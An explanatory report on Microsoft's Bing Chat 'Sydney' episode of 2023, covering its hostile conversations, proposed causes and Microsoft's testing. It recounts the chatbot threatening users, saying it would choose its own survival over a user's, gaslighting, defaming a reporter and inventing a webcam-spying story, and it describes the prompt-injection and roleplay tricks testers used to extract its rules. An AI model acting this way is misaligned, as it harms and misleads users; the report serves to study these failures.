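# What AI developers learned from Microsoft's Bing Chat "Sydney" episode of 2023

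## What did Bing Chat do in February 2023?

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023 and later renamed Copilot. It ran on a language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It could search the web, summarise the results and hold an open-ended conversation. Within about a week, some testers had published conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or declared its love for them. In many of these it called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot. On 17 February Microsoft capped the length of conversations. Most of the Sydney episode happened between those two dates.

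### How the chatbot worked

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next, and a chatbot uses that ability to continue a dialogue. The model retains nothing between messages, so the software around it has to resend all the information it needs each time. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), every message a user typed went to the model together with the recent conversation, the top web search results and a set of hidden instructions. A model's context window is the text it can take into account when it writes its next reply. Anything in that window can shape the reply, including an earlier quarrel with the user or a web page the search has just found.

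Microsoft called the hidden instructions a metaprompt, but the usual name is system prompt. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. A session is one continuous conversation, during which the model can still read earlier turns. When a Bing Chat user began a new session, the model could not read turns from earlier sessions.

A model trained only to predict text may continue a dialogue in any manner found in its training material, including a rude one. Developers therefore often then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters pick the replies they prefer and training rewards the model for producing similar ones. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT this way. Developers use RLHF and the system prompt, among other methods, to set a chatbot's persona, the consistent character and manner it shows users.

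### The launch and the leaked rules

Microsoft (2023) opened Bing Chat on 7 February as a limited preview on desktop computers. Everyone else could try sample queries and join a waitlist. The company described the model only as a next-generation OpenAI model "more powerful than ChatGPT", and confirmed in March that it was GPT-4. At first, conversations had no length limit, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

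The system prompt leaked within days. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, and Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Munich, each got the chatbot to print it through prompt injection, writing a message that the model treats as an instruction from someone with authority over it. Von Hagen claimed to be an OpenAI developer and asked for "the full Sydney document". The earliest press report on the leak listed in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* is dated 10 February. Microsoft confirmed to reporters that the leaked rules were genuine, according to The Verge's *Microsoft’s Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023).

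The programmer Simon Willison reprinted the version that von Hagen obtained (Willison (2023), in *Bing*). In it, Microsoft told the chatbot to identify itself as Bing Search, not to disclose the name Sydney, and to make its replies "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". If a user asked to see or change the rules, the chatbot was to decline because they were "confidential and permanent", a phrase that appeared repeatedly in later conversations.

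### The argument about the year

On 12 February a Reddit user, Curious_Evolver, asked the chatbot where Avatar was showing that day. It took this to mean the 2009 film. When the user specified the sequel, *Avatar: The Way of Water*, it replied that the film was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022. Asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. The user pointed out that December 2022 was therefore in the past, but the chatbot then said the year was 2022 and held to that for the rest of the conversation. It suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus. Later it called the user "unreasonable and stubborn", and it ended with an ultimatum to apologise, drop the subject or start again "with a better attitude". Two of those options appeared as clickable buttons, because the system prompt required suggestions for the user's next message after every reply.

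Willison quotes or paraphrases twelve of the user's messages and calls them highlights, so the conversation had at least twelve turns. Only screenshots survive, and the Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* noted that the paper could not independently verify such screenshots. There is still decent corroboration, because The Verge reported that Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, had recreated the quarrel by asking about a different film, *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*, and that Bing also told him it was 2022 and suggested he was delusional.

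This was the least provoked of the well-known exchanges. The user wanted a cinema listing, and the chatbot became hostile as it kept defending a plain factual error.

### The threats to Marvin von Hagen

Von Hagen had posted the leaked rules on Twitter. He told Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) that five days later, after joking with friends about what AI systems probably thought of each of them, he asked the chatbot about himself. In an exchange he published on 14 February, he gave his name, asked for the chatbot's honest opinion of him, and then asked whether protecting its rules from him was more important than not harming him. The chatbot searched the web for his name and found his tweets about the leak. It replied that its rules mattered more than not harming him, that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first", and that it would report him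 to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

The exchange in that screenshot is one turn long, and Bing Chat was already menacing in its first reply, so long conversations cannot fully explain its behavior. The user's question introduced the choice between rules and harm, and the search gave Bing Chat a reason to treat the user as an adversary. Much of the rest came from the system prompt. Bing Chat repeated that its rules were "confidential and permanent" and paraphrased its safety instructions almost line by line, including the ban on creative writing for influential politicians.

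Press reports quote several different replies to von Hagen, so he evidently asked more than once. In Time's version, the chatbot called him talented and curious as well as a potential threat. Jerz (2023), in *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, quotes another reply, in which von Hagen asked whose survival mattered more and the chatbot answered, "I would probably choose my own". Toby Ord, a research fellow at Oxford, shared a longer exchange on Twitter, and Fox Business reported it in *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info*. The roundup *Bing Unbound* includes what appears to be the same threat, that the chatbot could publish the user's personal information and ruin "your chances of getting a job or a degree". All of these accounts rely on screenshots.

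Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce such behaviour and found that pasting in other people's messages never worked. He got further by asking about von Hagen. At first the chatbot replied that the leak did not bother it and that it would not retaliate. Thompson then told it to pretend to be Sydney, free of all rules, and to describe its revenge. It wrote several paragraphs, which disappeared before he could capture them. In a new session he had it invent an opposite of itself, which it named Venom, and asked what Venom would do to Kevin Liu. He spent about two hours on this and published screenshots of selected replies. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) summarised this in one line, saying that Thompson got Bing "to vow revenge on a German student", and left out his instruction to pretend, which was a large part of what happened.

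### The webcam claim

The story that Bing Chat had spied on Microsoft's staff has a similar omission. The chatbot told a member of The Verge's staff that it had watched its developers through their laptop webcams, had seen them flirt and complain about their bosses, and could switch the cameras on and off without their noticing. According to Tangermann, in *Bing AI Claims It Spied on Microsoft Employees Through Their Webcams*, the tester had asked for a "juicy story"; *Bing Unbound* describes the request as one for inside gossip about Microsoft. The Verge presented the exchange as an example of a user steering the chatbot towards a certain end. Its report quotes one passage and summarises the rest, without giving the length of the conversation.

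Axios added that the chatbot "almost certainly can't do this", and Time said it had offered no evidence. Most likely, someone asked for gossip and the model made some up. Inventing gossip is still a fault in a search engine, which many people will use to find facts, but it is a different fault from surveillance or from becoming hostile to a user who had asked about cinema times.

### Kevin Roose's two hours

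The most famous conversation is also the best preserved. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to the chatbot for about two hours on the evening of 14 February. He had already seen other people's screenshots, as he explained in The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild and Why AI Could Be the Story* (2023). Two days later, the paper published his column and a transcript of about 10,000 words, omitting only some annotations with links (Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*). Readers can therefore count turns and see what came before each outburst.

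Roose sent 61 messages. He began by asking about the chatbot's code name and rules, and it answered that it was happy with the rules and wouldn't change any of them. In his 15th message, he brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the personality that a person represses. The chatbot replied that it probably had nothing to repress. In his 16th message, Roose pressed it to try, and to be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot prefaced its answer by calling the whole thing an experiment and "not the real me", then wrote the line that became the headline, "I want to be alive".

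Roose then asked what destructive acts the shadow self might enjoy. Three times in the conversation, the chatbot began to list or explain such acts, and a safety filter replaced its answer with a stock apology. Only Roose's descriptions of those answers exist. When he persisted, the chatbot called him pushy and manipulative and asked him to leave it alone. He apologised, the exchange became friendly again, and he moved to lighter topics.

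The chatbot declared its love in reply to Roose's 44th message. Roose wrote in the column that this came "out of nowhere", but the transcript only partly supports that. Two messages earlier, he had told the chatbot that he trusted and liked it. It offered to share a secret, and he asked for one it had never told anyone. He hadn't asked for romance, though, and what followed is harder to attribute to him. He said he was happily married, asked to change the subject, and suggested films and then programming languages, but each time the chatbot returned to the subject of love. Thirteen replies in a row, from the 46th to the 58th, end with the same three questions: "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" Only a request for help with buying a rake produced an ordinary search answer, and two messages later the chatbot was again saying it wanted to be loved.

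Roose's transcript shows at least two kinds of behaviour. The dark wishes Bing expressed were mostly a competent answer to his request for them. The blogger Zvi argued this at the time in *AI #1*, and compared the conversation to a reporter trying to get a source to talk. Bing's fixation on love is better evidence that something had gone wrong, because it persisted against Roose's repeated and explicit wishes.

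Two more cases have weaker records. In a long conversation with Matt O'Brien, a reporter at the Associated Press, the chatbot complained about news coverage of its mistakes, then compared him to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. Zvi quotes the AP's account and regrets that the agency described the conversation instead of printing it, as the Times had done with another. Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording in which the chatbot wrote that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, then deleted the message. The recording is stronger evidence than a still image, and it shows the same filter that Roose and Thompson encountered.

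### Who could use it, and what harm came of it

Everyone in these stories had early access. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post of 15 February on the lessons of the first week, describes the testers as "a select set of people" in more than 169 countries. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that thousands had used the product, while an executive put the waitlist at "multiple millions". Two weeks after the launch, more than one million people had access to the preview, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*. It is unclear how many were using it on any given day in between. Journalists, researchers and technically minded students were prominent among those who published accounts of it, and many of them were looking for its limits.

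Hostile conversations were probably a small share of the total, but the published figures do not measure them. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, but a conversation that short could still include a quarrel or a threat.

Roose had trouble sleeping after his conversation with the chatbot. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told The Washington Post that it sometimes defamed real people, often left users "deeply emotionally disturbed" and sometimes suggested that users harm others. The murder allegation against O'Brien fits the charge of defamation. None of the February reports covered here describes the chatbot carrying out a threat, breaking into a device or publishing anyone's private data. The personal details it listed about von Hagen were already public. He told Time that he did not feel personally at risk because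 the tool could do so little, but that he was "scared in the long term". Roose likewise noted that the chatbot could only talk about hacking and propaganda.

### Documented and inferred responses

Microsoft responded publicly almost at once. In its post of 15 February, it attributed the odd replies mainly to very long sessions and to users' own tone. The same day, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the company might experiment with limiting the length of conversations. An update for long-running conversations followed on 16 February. On 17 February, Microsoft introduced the first conversation cap, of five turns per session and fifty per day. It justified the cap in a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, saying that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model".

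The cap is a documented response, meaning that Microsoft itself linked the change to Bing Chat's behaviour. Microsoft may have had other motives for the daily limit. Zvi suspected that it might be as much about saving money as about manners, and Microsoft's stated reason concerns the length of a session, which a daily limit does not directly control.

An inferred response is a change that fits the episode in time or content but that the company never linked to it. There was a borderline case in February. The Verge had the impression that Microsoft was removing the triggers for unpleasant replies one by one, and Thompson wondered whether an update explained why other people's prompts failed for him. Microsoft said it was adjusting the chatbot's replies, but not which ones or how. Since a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, a prompt that stops working is weak evidence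 of a fix.

The distinction between documented and inferred responses matters more for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because they had their own reasons to change their chatbots in 2023. A slower launch, a limit on conversation length or a new rule about persona might have come from watching Bing Chat, from the company's own testing, or from plans made before the episode. A response is documented if the company named Bing Chat's behaviour as a reason, and inferred if the only evidence is the date or a resemblance, however close.

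## Why did Bing Chat behave that way?

Microsoft gave a partial explanation eight days after the launch, and outsiders soon proposed others. Most of them are compatible because they explain different things. Microsoft's account addresses why long conversations went wrong. The theory that Microsoft skipped part of the usual training would explain why Bing Chat seemed to go wrong so much more readily than ChatGPT. Other proposed causes, such as the system prompt and the search results, could explain only some of the famous exchanges.

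### Microsoft's explanation of 15 February

Microsoft said in its 15 February post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing Chat could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes matched the user's tone. Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it.

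Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023) paraphrased the confusion as the chatbot "forgetting" what it was trying to answer. Forgetting is a different fault, which happens when early turns no longer fit in the context window. A confused model still has those turns in its context, along with much other text. Microsoft's remedy suggests confusion. When it introduced the conversation cap two days later, it said that the context had to be cleared after each session so that the model would not get confused, according to the announcement that OnMSFT reprinted. Clearing the context is a sensible way to stop old text from interfering with new replies, but it would be an odd remedy if the model had already lost that text.

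The chatbot clearly mirrored Ben Thompson in a conversation reprinted in Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech*. Thompson told it that it was being a bad assistant and asked why. It denied this, said he was the one making things difficult, and finished by asking, in nearly the same words he had used, "Why are you a bad researcher?"

The explanation fits other cases less well. The chatbot declared its love for Roose at his 44th message, far beyond 15, but the Avatar quarrel may have lasted only a dozen turns, and the chatbot threatened von Hagen in the first reply of a conversation. Mirroring also doesn't explain why a request for cinema times ended in insults, or why the chatbot kept returning to love after Roose asked it to stop.

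### How one hostile reply leads to the next

The way a language model produces text accounts for some of what Microsoft left out. As Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe it, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given all the tokens so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same holds for whole replies. If s stands for the system prompt and search results, u for the user's messages and r for the chatbot's replies, the software draws the third reply from the distribution

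P(r₃ | s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, u₃)

The chatbot's next reply also depends on its earlier replies, r₁ and r₂. If one of them was rude, the rudeness is evidence of how this speaker talks.

The Avatar conversation shows how this could build up, though only Microsoft could have seen the actual probabilities:

1. The user asks for showings. The context contains the system prompt, some search results and a polite question, all of which make an assistant's reply likely. The reply is polite but wrong about the release.
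2. The user corrects it. In the human writing that the model learned from, people who are corrected sometimes apologise and sometimes defend themselves. Here the chatbot defends itself.
3. The user objects again. The text now contains a speaker who has denied a plain fact and stood by the denial. Such speakers tend to go on doing so, which makes an apology less likely than it was a turn earlier.
4. The chatbot calls the user unreasonable and stubborn. The insult enters the context, and every later reply has to continue a dialogue in which this speaker insults people. The system prompt is still there, but it makes up a smaller share of the text with each turn.

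Some invented numbers show why length matters. Suppose one reply in a hundred turns hostile when the conversation has been calm, but one in two does once the context contains a hostile reply. A five-turn session then has about a 5 percent chance of containing a hostile reply, and a 60-turn session about a 45 percent chance. A long session also leaves more turns in which the hostility can continue. A short session can still go badly if hostile material enters the context at the start, as happened when the chatbot's search turned up von Hagen's tweets about its leaked rules.

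The chatbot's tendency to copy its own earlier replies explains Roose's conversation better than mirroring the user does. Reply after reply ended with the same three questions, and Roose had written nothing like them. When he asked about a rake, an ordinary search answer became likely for one turn, but the chatbot's declarations of love were still in the context, so it was likely to return to them.

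Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the Microsoft business unit that included Bing, described a more specific fault on Twitter in early 2023. Chatbot software marks who wrote each passage with labels that the user never sees. Parakhin wrote that Bing Chat had "a tagging issue" in long conversations and that the model lost track of who had said what. It then continued the existing pattern, so an argument was likely to continue. Users could exploit this by writing rude or strange messages for several turns, until the model began predicting the user's next message instead of answering.

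gHacks' *Microsoft reveals how it integrated OpenAI's GPT model into Bing* reported that Microsoft then launched a new tagging system, which it hoped would end the sudden outbursts. That makes the new tagging a documented response, and it suggests that Microsoft took the diagnosis seriously. It does not show how much of the hostility came from bad labels, because the conversation caps were in force at the same time.

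### Did Microsoft skip the usual training?

Every chatbot of this kind, including ChatGPT, rereads its own conversation, so the context alone cannot explain why Bing Chat and ChatGPT seemed so different. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed in a comment on the forum LessWrong that Bing Chat ran on an early GPT-4, and that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues instead of putting it through RLHF. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material.) He suggested that OpenAI might have been unwilling to share the user feedback and paid ratings behind ChatGPT. Daring Fireball quoted the comment the day after Microsoft's post, and Willison said in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* that it matched some of his own suspicions.

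A model fine-tuned on sample dialogues learns to imitate conversations that go well, but it may see few examples of how to recover from one that has gone badly. Once a user steers it away from anything resembling the samples, it falls back on what it learned from the rest of its training text, and each strange reply takes it further from the samples. In RLHF, raters judge the model's own replies, so they can mark down an insult or a repeated phrase when one appears. Branwen observed that ChatGPT tended to return quickly to its normal manner after an odd reply, whereas Bing Chat got steadily odder.

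On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running "an early version" of it, GeekWire reported. Jordi Ribas, who led search and AI at Microsoft, wrote in *Building the New Bing* that OpenAI had shared the model in summer 2022. OpenAI said that GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022 and that it then spent about six months fine-tuning the model with human feedback and other methods. A copy from that summer would have missed most of this fine-tuning, although Microsoft may have received newer copies before February. OpenAI also reportedly warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot without more training, and Jacob Roach of Digital Trends judged that events had proved the warning right.

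The evidence about RLHF itself is thinner. Bing Chat's repetitiveness is typical of models that have not had RLHF, since raters dislike repetition. Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering at Microsoft, described at some length how the model was prepared, and mentioned fine-tuning and automated checks but not RLHF. Many engineers count RLHF as fine-tuning, though, so the omission doesn't prove much. On 1 March, a user asked Parakhin what changed when people switched between the chatbot's new modes, and he mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" among other things. Branwen took this as a sign that RLHF was a recent addition, but it shows only that some of Bing's models had gone through it by March.

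Microsoft's announcement confirmed that Bing Chat had been running on an early version of GPT-4. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly how much RLHF the February model had received, so Branwen went too far when he later wrote that the announcement had confirmed his theory.

More RLHF might not have fixed every problem, for two reasons. First, Shanahan and colleagues point to experiments by Perez and others in which some forms of RLHF made models more inclined to express a desire for self-preservation. Second, the effect of the training depends on what the raters reward, so a chatbot could become more polite and still say that it would choose its own survival over a user's.

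The other reason to doubt that an unfinished GPT-4 was the whole cause comes from India, where Microsoft had tried Sydney out before the launch. In Latent Space's *Shopify’s AI Phase Transition*, a podcast interview of April 2026, Parakhin recalled that the first version there ran on Turing-Megatron, a model built by Microsoft and NVIDIA, and that people were already complaining that the chatbot was gaslighting them. If he is right, something that Microsoft carried over from one model to the next must have contributed, perhaps the prompt, the sample dialogues or the intended personality. Willison lists a forum complaint about a misbehaving "Sidney" from a user in India, dated 23 November 2022, but it is unclear which model that user was talking to.

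### The personality Microsoft was aiming for

Parakhin said in the same interview that Sydney's character was deliberate. His team had put a lot of effort into "personality shaping", a practice he brought from the Russian company Yandex, where he had worked on a digital assistant called Alice. They had learned from experiments that a chatbot should be polite but slightly on edge, because that draws people in.

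This account seems to conflict with Microsoft's post of 15 February, which said the company had not intended the tone of the bad replies. Both could be true, since a team might aim for a little edge and get a lot more of it, especially when each edgy reply makes the next one likelier. But Parakhin has not been entirely consistent. In early 2023 he called the problem a genuine surprise and wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without a single complaint of this type. That is hard to reconcile with the forum post of November 2022 or with his own later anecdote about gaslighting. He also told the story in 2026 as a fond memory, and it credits his team with the part of Sydney that people enjoyed. His account is plausible, but it needs support from someone else who was there.

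Parakhin also said in early 2023 that the team could make the chatbot very interesting and creative, or keep it very close to its sources, but found it extremely hard to do both. Microsoft was then preparing a switch to let users choose between the two. The February version may have been nearer the creative end, though Parakhin didn't say so.

### The system prompt and the search results

The leaked system prompt included an instruction to give entertaining replies but none to give edgy ones. Parakhin disputed that the leaks were complete. He told the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the real prompt would contain sample exchanges, which the widely shared version lacked. Microsoft had confirmed that the leaked rules were genuine, and both statements can be true if the leak omitted the samples. Samples would be a natural way to demonstrate a personality, so the published text isn't enough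 to determine how much of Sydney's manner came from the prompt.

The known rules gave the chatbot something to defend. In the exchange that Daring Fireball reprinted, Thompson announced a new rule that the chatbot could not disagree with him. He had not asked to see its rules, but it told him in two consecutive replies that they were "confidential and permanent". An instruction to guard a secret makes anyone who mentions the secret seem like an intruder, which helps to explain the hostility towards von Hagen. It does not explain the Avatar quarrel, which was about a date.

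The search component is a more likely source of that quarrel. Thompson, in *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, described the new Bing as a combination of an OpenAI model whose knowledge apparently stopped in 2021 and live results from the search engine. A model with that cut-off would have learned to treat the *Avatar* sequel as a future release, while current information put the date at February 2023. The chatbot failed to reconcile the two in its reply. This explains the error, but the insults that followed still need one of the other explanations.

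Microsoft fed search results to the model to make its replies more accurate, a practice it called grounding. Ribas, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Prometheus*, said the system generated its own search queries from the conversation. New pages could reach the chatbot within seconds if their websites notified Bing of them. If a user asked about Sydney, a news report that Sydney threatened people was a relevant result. Branwen argued that this created a feedback loop, in which the strangest conversations got the most attention online, the chatbot retrieved the coverage when users asked about Sydney, and the coverage gave the model a description of Sydney's character.

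The loop probably made some conversations worse, including ones where the chatbot brought up von Hagen's tweets or its own press coverage. But it cannot have started the behaviour, because the complaint from India came more than two months before there was any press coverage to retrieve.

### Playing a part

Shanahan, of DeepMind and Imperial College London, and his co-authors use Bing Chat as an example in their paper, which offers a way to describe this behavior without treating the chatbot as a person. In their account, a system prompt sketches a character, and the model continues the dialogue as that character plausibly would. Because the sketch is short, the growing conversation can add to it or overwrite it, and a user can unintentionally lead the chatbot into a different role.

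The roles a model can play come from its training text, which is full of novels, scripts and interviews. Rejected lovers are common in fiction, and so are AI systems that turn on people to save themselves. This explains why Bing Chat's failures took such familiar forms, which the other explanations do not. A model that was merely confused could have produced nonsense, but Bing Chat's conversation with Roose followed the plot of a love triangle, with his wife as the rival.

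Shanahan and colleagues add that the model never settles on one character in advance. They compare it to someone answering twenty questions who has not picked an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If asked for the final answer again, the answerer may name a different object. Similarly, a range of characters would fit what a chatbot has said so far, and each reply narrows that range. Bing Chat's answers about von Hagen, which ranged from forgiving to menacing, are consistent with this account, but they are weak evidence for it because any system that draws its words at random would also give varying answers. On their account, the hostile replies did not reveal a true self that Microsoft's rules had been suppressing.

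This account does not explain why Bing Chat adopted such characters more readily than ChatGPT, which also learned from novels and films. The authors also say that their argument concerns models before RLHF or similar training, and that it is unclear how well it holds afterwards. The account is therefore most plausible if Branwen was right about Bing Chat's training.

### What the companies have confirmed

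Microsoft confirmed that long sessions confused the model, that it mirrored users' tone, and that it was an early GPT-4. The evidence for the tagging fault and the deliberately edgy personality is mainly Parakhin's word, although the reported change to the tagging system supports his account of the fault. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly endorsed any of the explanations. The shortage of RLHF remains a guess, though a good one, because it is the simplest explanation for how easily Bing Chat left its intended persona. The hostile text in the context explains why it so rarely returned to that persona.

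Another company would want to know which of these causes its own chatbot might share.

| Cause | Standing | If true, what it implies for another company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text stays in the context | Microsoft confirmed that long sessions caused confusion; the turn-by-turn account is an inference | Any chatbot that rereads its conversation runs some risk. A fresh session removes the old text but cannot prevent a bad first reply. |
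| The model mirrors the user's tone | Confirmed by Microsoft | Polite test conversations will miss the problem, so testers need to be rude. |
| Faulty speaker labels | Stated by Parakhin; gHacks reported a new tagging system | This is an ordinary software fault. A company with sound labels would not share it. |
| Little or no RLHF | A guess, apart from the early GPT-4, which Microsoft confirmed | The risk is greatest for a company that licenses an unfinished model and releases it quickly. Thorough training should reduce it a good deal. |
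| A deliberately edgy personality | Stated by Parakhin in 2026 | The risk comes from a design choice, and a better model would not remove it. |
| A system prompt with secrets to guard | An inference from the leaked rules and the replies | Developers can reduce the risk by rewriting the prompt, for instance by letting the chatbot discuss its rules. |
| Web results about the chatbot itself | Microsoft confirmed that results reach the model; the feedback loop is an inference | Only chatbots that can search are exposed, and the exposure grows with their notoriety. |
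| Characters learned from the training text | A way of describing the behaviour, which neither company has confirmed | Every model trained on a broad range of human writing has such characters available. Training can make them less likely to appear, but a new prompt will not remove them. |

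## Could testing have caught it, at Microsoft or at other developers?

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was probably wrong when he told Roose on 15 February 2023, the day after Roose's long conversation with Bing Chat, that things like this would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Users in India had reported very similar behaviour three months earlier, and a few dozen long, bad-tempered test conversations would have given Microsoft a good chance of seeing it before the launch. If Scott was right, Microsoft had little choice but to let the public find the fault, and other developers would be in the same position.

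### What Scott and his colleagues claimed

Scott's explanation was that the further a user teases the model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*). Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended the release along similar lines in an NPR story, LAist's *Microsoft's New AI Chatbot Has Been Saying Some 'Crazy And Unhinged Things'*. He said that Microsoft had not expected hours-long conversations that veered into personal territory, and that a company can find only so many problems in a lab. He said there were a handful of bad cases among a million testers.

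Microsoft also admitted that it "didn't fully envision" people using the chatbot for social entertainment, in a post quoted in Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* A company is unlikely to test for a use it has not envisioned, but such a test was still possible. Scott's explanation comes close to describing one, in which testers would tease the model for a long time and see what it writes.

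Scott's claim is true in a weaker form. No team can predict every conversation, and nobody at Microsoft would have scripted Roose's. But a tester did not need that exact conversation to find the behaviour. Von Hagen got a threat by asking the chatbot about himself, and Marcus Hutchins recreated the *Avatar* quarrel with a different film. The best evidence for Scott's claim is that Ben Thompson pasted in messages that had provoked the chatbot for other people and got no such reaction. A tester who tried each provocation once could easily have missed the behaviour.

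### The complaints from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called "Sidney". *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the trouble began when Gupta compared the chatbot to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that no one would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it answered, "You are either delusional or paranoid." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes its response to the idea of feedback: "I do not learn or change from your feedback. I am perfect and superior."

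Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, Semafor reported. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what the users were talking about and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, the AI sceptic Gary Marcus judged that a post of 5 December already showed the gaslighting and passive-aggressive emoticons that became familiar in February. The thread attracted wide attention only on 20 February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data-mapping firm Nomic, wrote about it on Mastodon.

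The thread has some weaknesses as evidence. Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not authenticate the replies, and Microsoft did not comment when asked. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* pointed out that Gupta also swore at the chatbot and grew more aggressive as the argument went on. Still, a hoax is unlikely, because the thread dates from November and a hoaxer would have had nothing to imitate until Bing Chat's manner became famous in February.

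Replying for Microsoft about the trial, Caitlin Roulston, a director of communications, told The Verge that Sydney was "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models", which Microsoft had begun testing in India in late 2020. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023) has a fuller version of her statement, in which she added that insights from the trial had helped inform the new Bing and that Microsoft was still tuning its techniques.

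The statement does not show which model Gupta was using. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* reported that the trial took place in India and Indonesia some time between November and January. This fits Microsoft's date if the trial continued while the models changed. Microsoft reportedly also tried an early GPT-4 in India that winter without OpenAI's board knowing.

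If Gupta was talking to GPT-4, the complaint gave Microsoft direct notice of the fault. The complaint is weaker evidence about the February version if Gupta was talking to an older model, but a team that knew its last model had told a user "You are irrelevant and doomed" would still have had good reason to check whether the next one did the same.

The team apparently did not know about the complaints. According to Semafor, Parakhin first denied that there had been any, then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis. Semafor argues that executives can be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but that they should have known chatbots go astray under provocation, especially after Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 because it was posting racist messages.

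The complaints do not strictly refute Scott's claim, because Gupta was a member of the public and not a lab tester. They are stronger evidence against the conclusion people drew from it, that Microsoft had to launch Bing Chat to find out how it behaved. Users in Microsoft's earlier, smaller public trial had already found and reported the fault, though such a trial is a useful test only if somebody at the company reads the complaints.

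### What Microsoft did test

Microsoft did substantial testing before the launch. It reported in April 2023 that this began in late summer 2022 with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Microsoft and OpenAI first red-teamed GPT-4 without any added safeguards. A team of experts later ran numerous rounds on Bing Chat itself, and other testers looked for faults without trying to make it misbehave.

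Hanna Wallach, who led the research on harmful content for Bing Chat, gave more detail in a podcast interview, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*. Red teaming turns up individual failures, she explained, but a developer also needs to measure how common they are and whether a fix has worked. Her team found that existing test sets often lacked clear definitions of what they measured, so it built its own method. Taken together, her account and Microsoft's describe three steps:

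1. Researchers wrote templates for requests that might draw out harmful content. One was a question about how to convince a sister that dating a certain kind of person was wrong. Filling the blanks from word lists produced many versions, each aimed at a particular harm, such as a stereotype about an ethnic group.
2. A second chatbot took the part of the user and held simulated conversations with Bing Chat.
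3. GPT-4 labelled the conversations as harmful or not. The team had adapted its guidelines for human experts and kept revising them until the model's labels agreed well enough with the experts' own.

This machinery could probably have found Sydney's behavior, because a program that plays the user can keep an argument going for sixty turns and repeat it after every change to the product. But Wallach's examples of inputs all concern what users ask about social groups, and none resembles a quarrel over a film's release date. She did say that a chatbot should never threaten violence, so her team might well have counted a violent threat as a failure. It is less clear how the scoring would have treated a chatbot that sulked or told a married man it loved him.

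Microsoft wrote that it learned about the trouble with very long sessions "during the preview period", so its earlier tests had evidently not revealed it. Microsoft described its simulations without stating how many turns they ran for. They may have been too short, or long enough but scored for the wrong things.

Tay's bigoted output may be part of the reason. Scott called Tay a catalysing event for Microsoft, and CTech's *Bird's eye view* reports that the company set up its responsible AI department as a result. A department with that history would naturally look hardest for content that demeans groups, and might look less for a chatbot that became hostile to its user. This is an inference, but it fits the templates Wallach described.

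Sarah Bird, who led the engineering side of that department, said at the launch that Microsoft had developed a new way of using generative tools to identify risks. In August 2023 she told CTech, more modestly, that her team had worked for a long time to get the technology ready, "but it was not fully ...". Asked about Sydney, she said Microsoft was still working out with linguists and researchers when humanlike behaviour becomes unacceptable. Without an agreed standard, testers have difficulty marking a reply as a failure, but a search engine calling its users delusional is a clear case.

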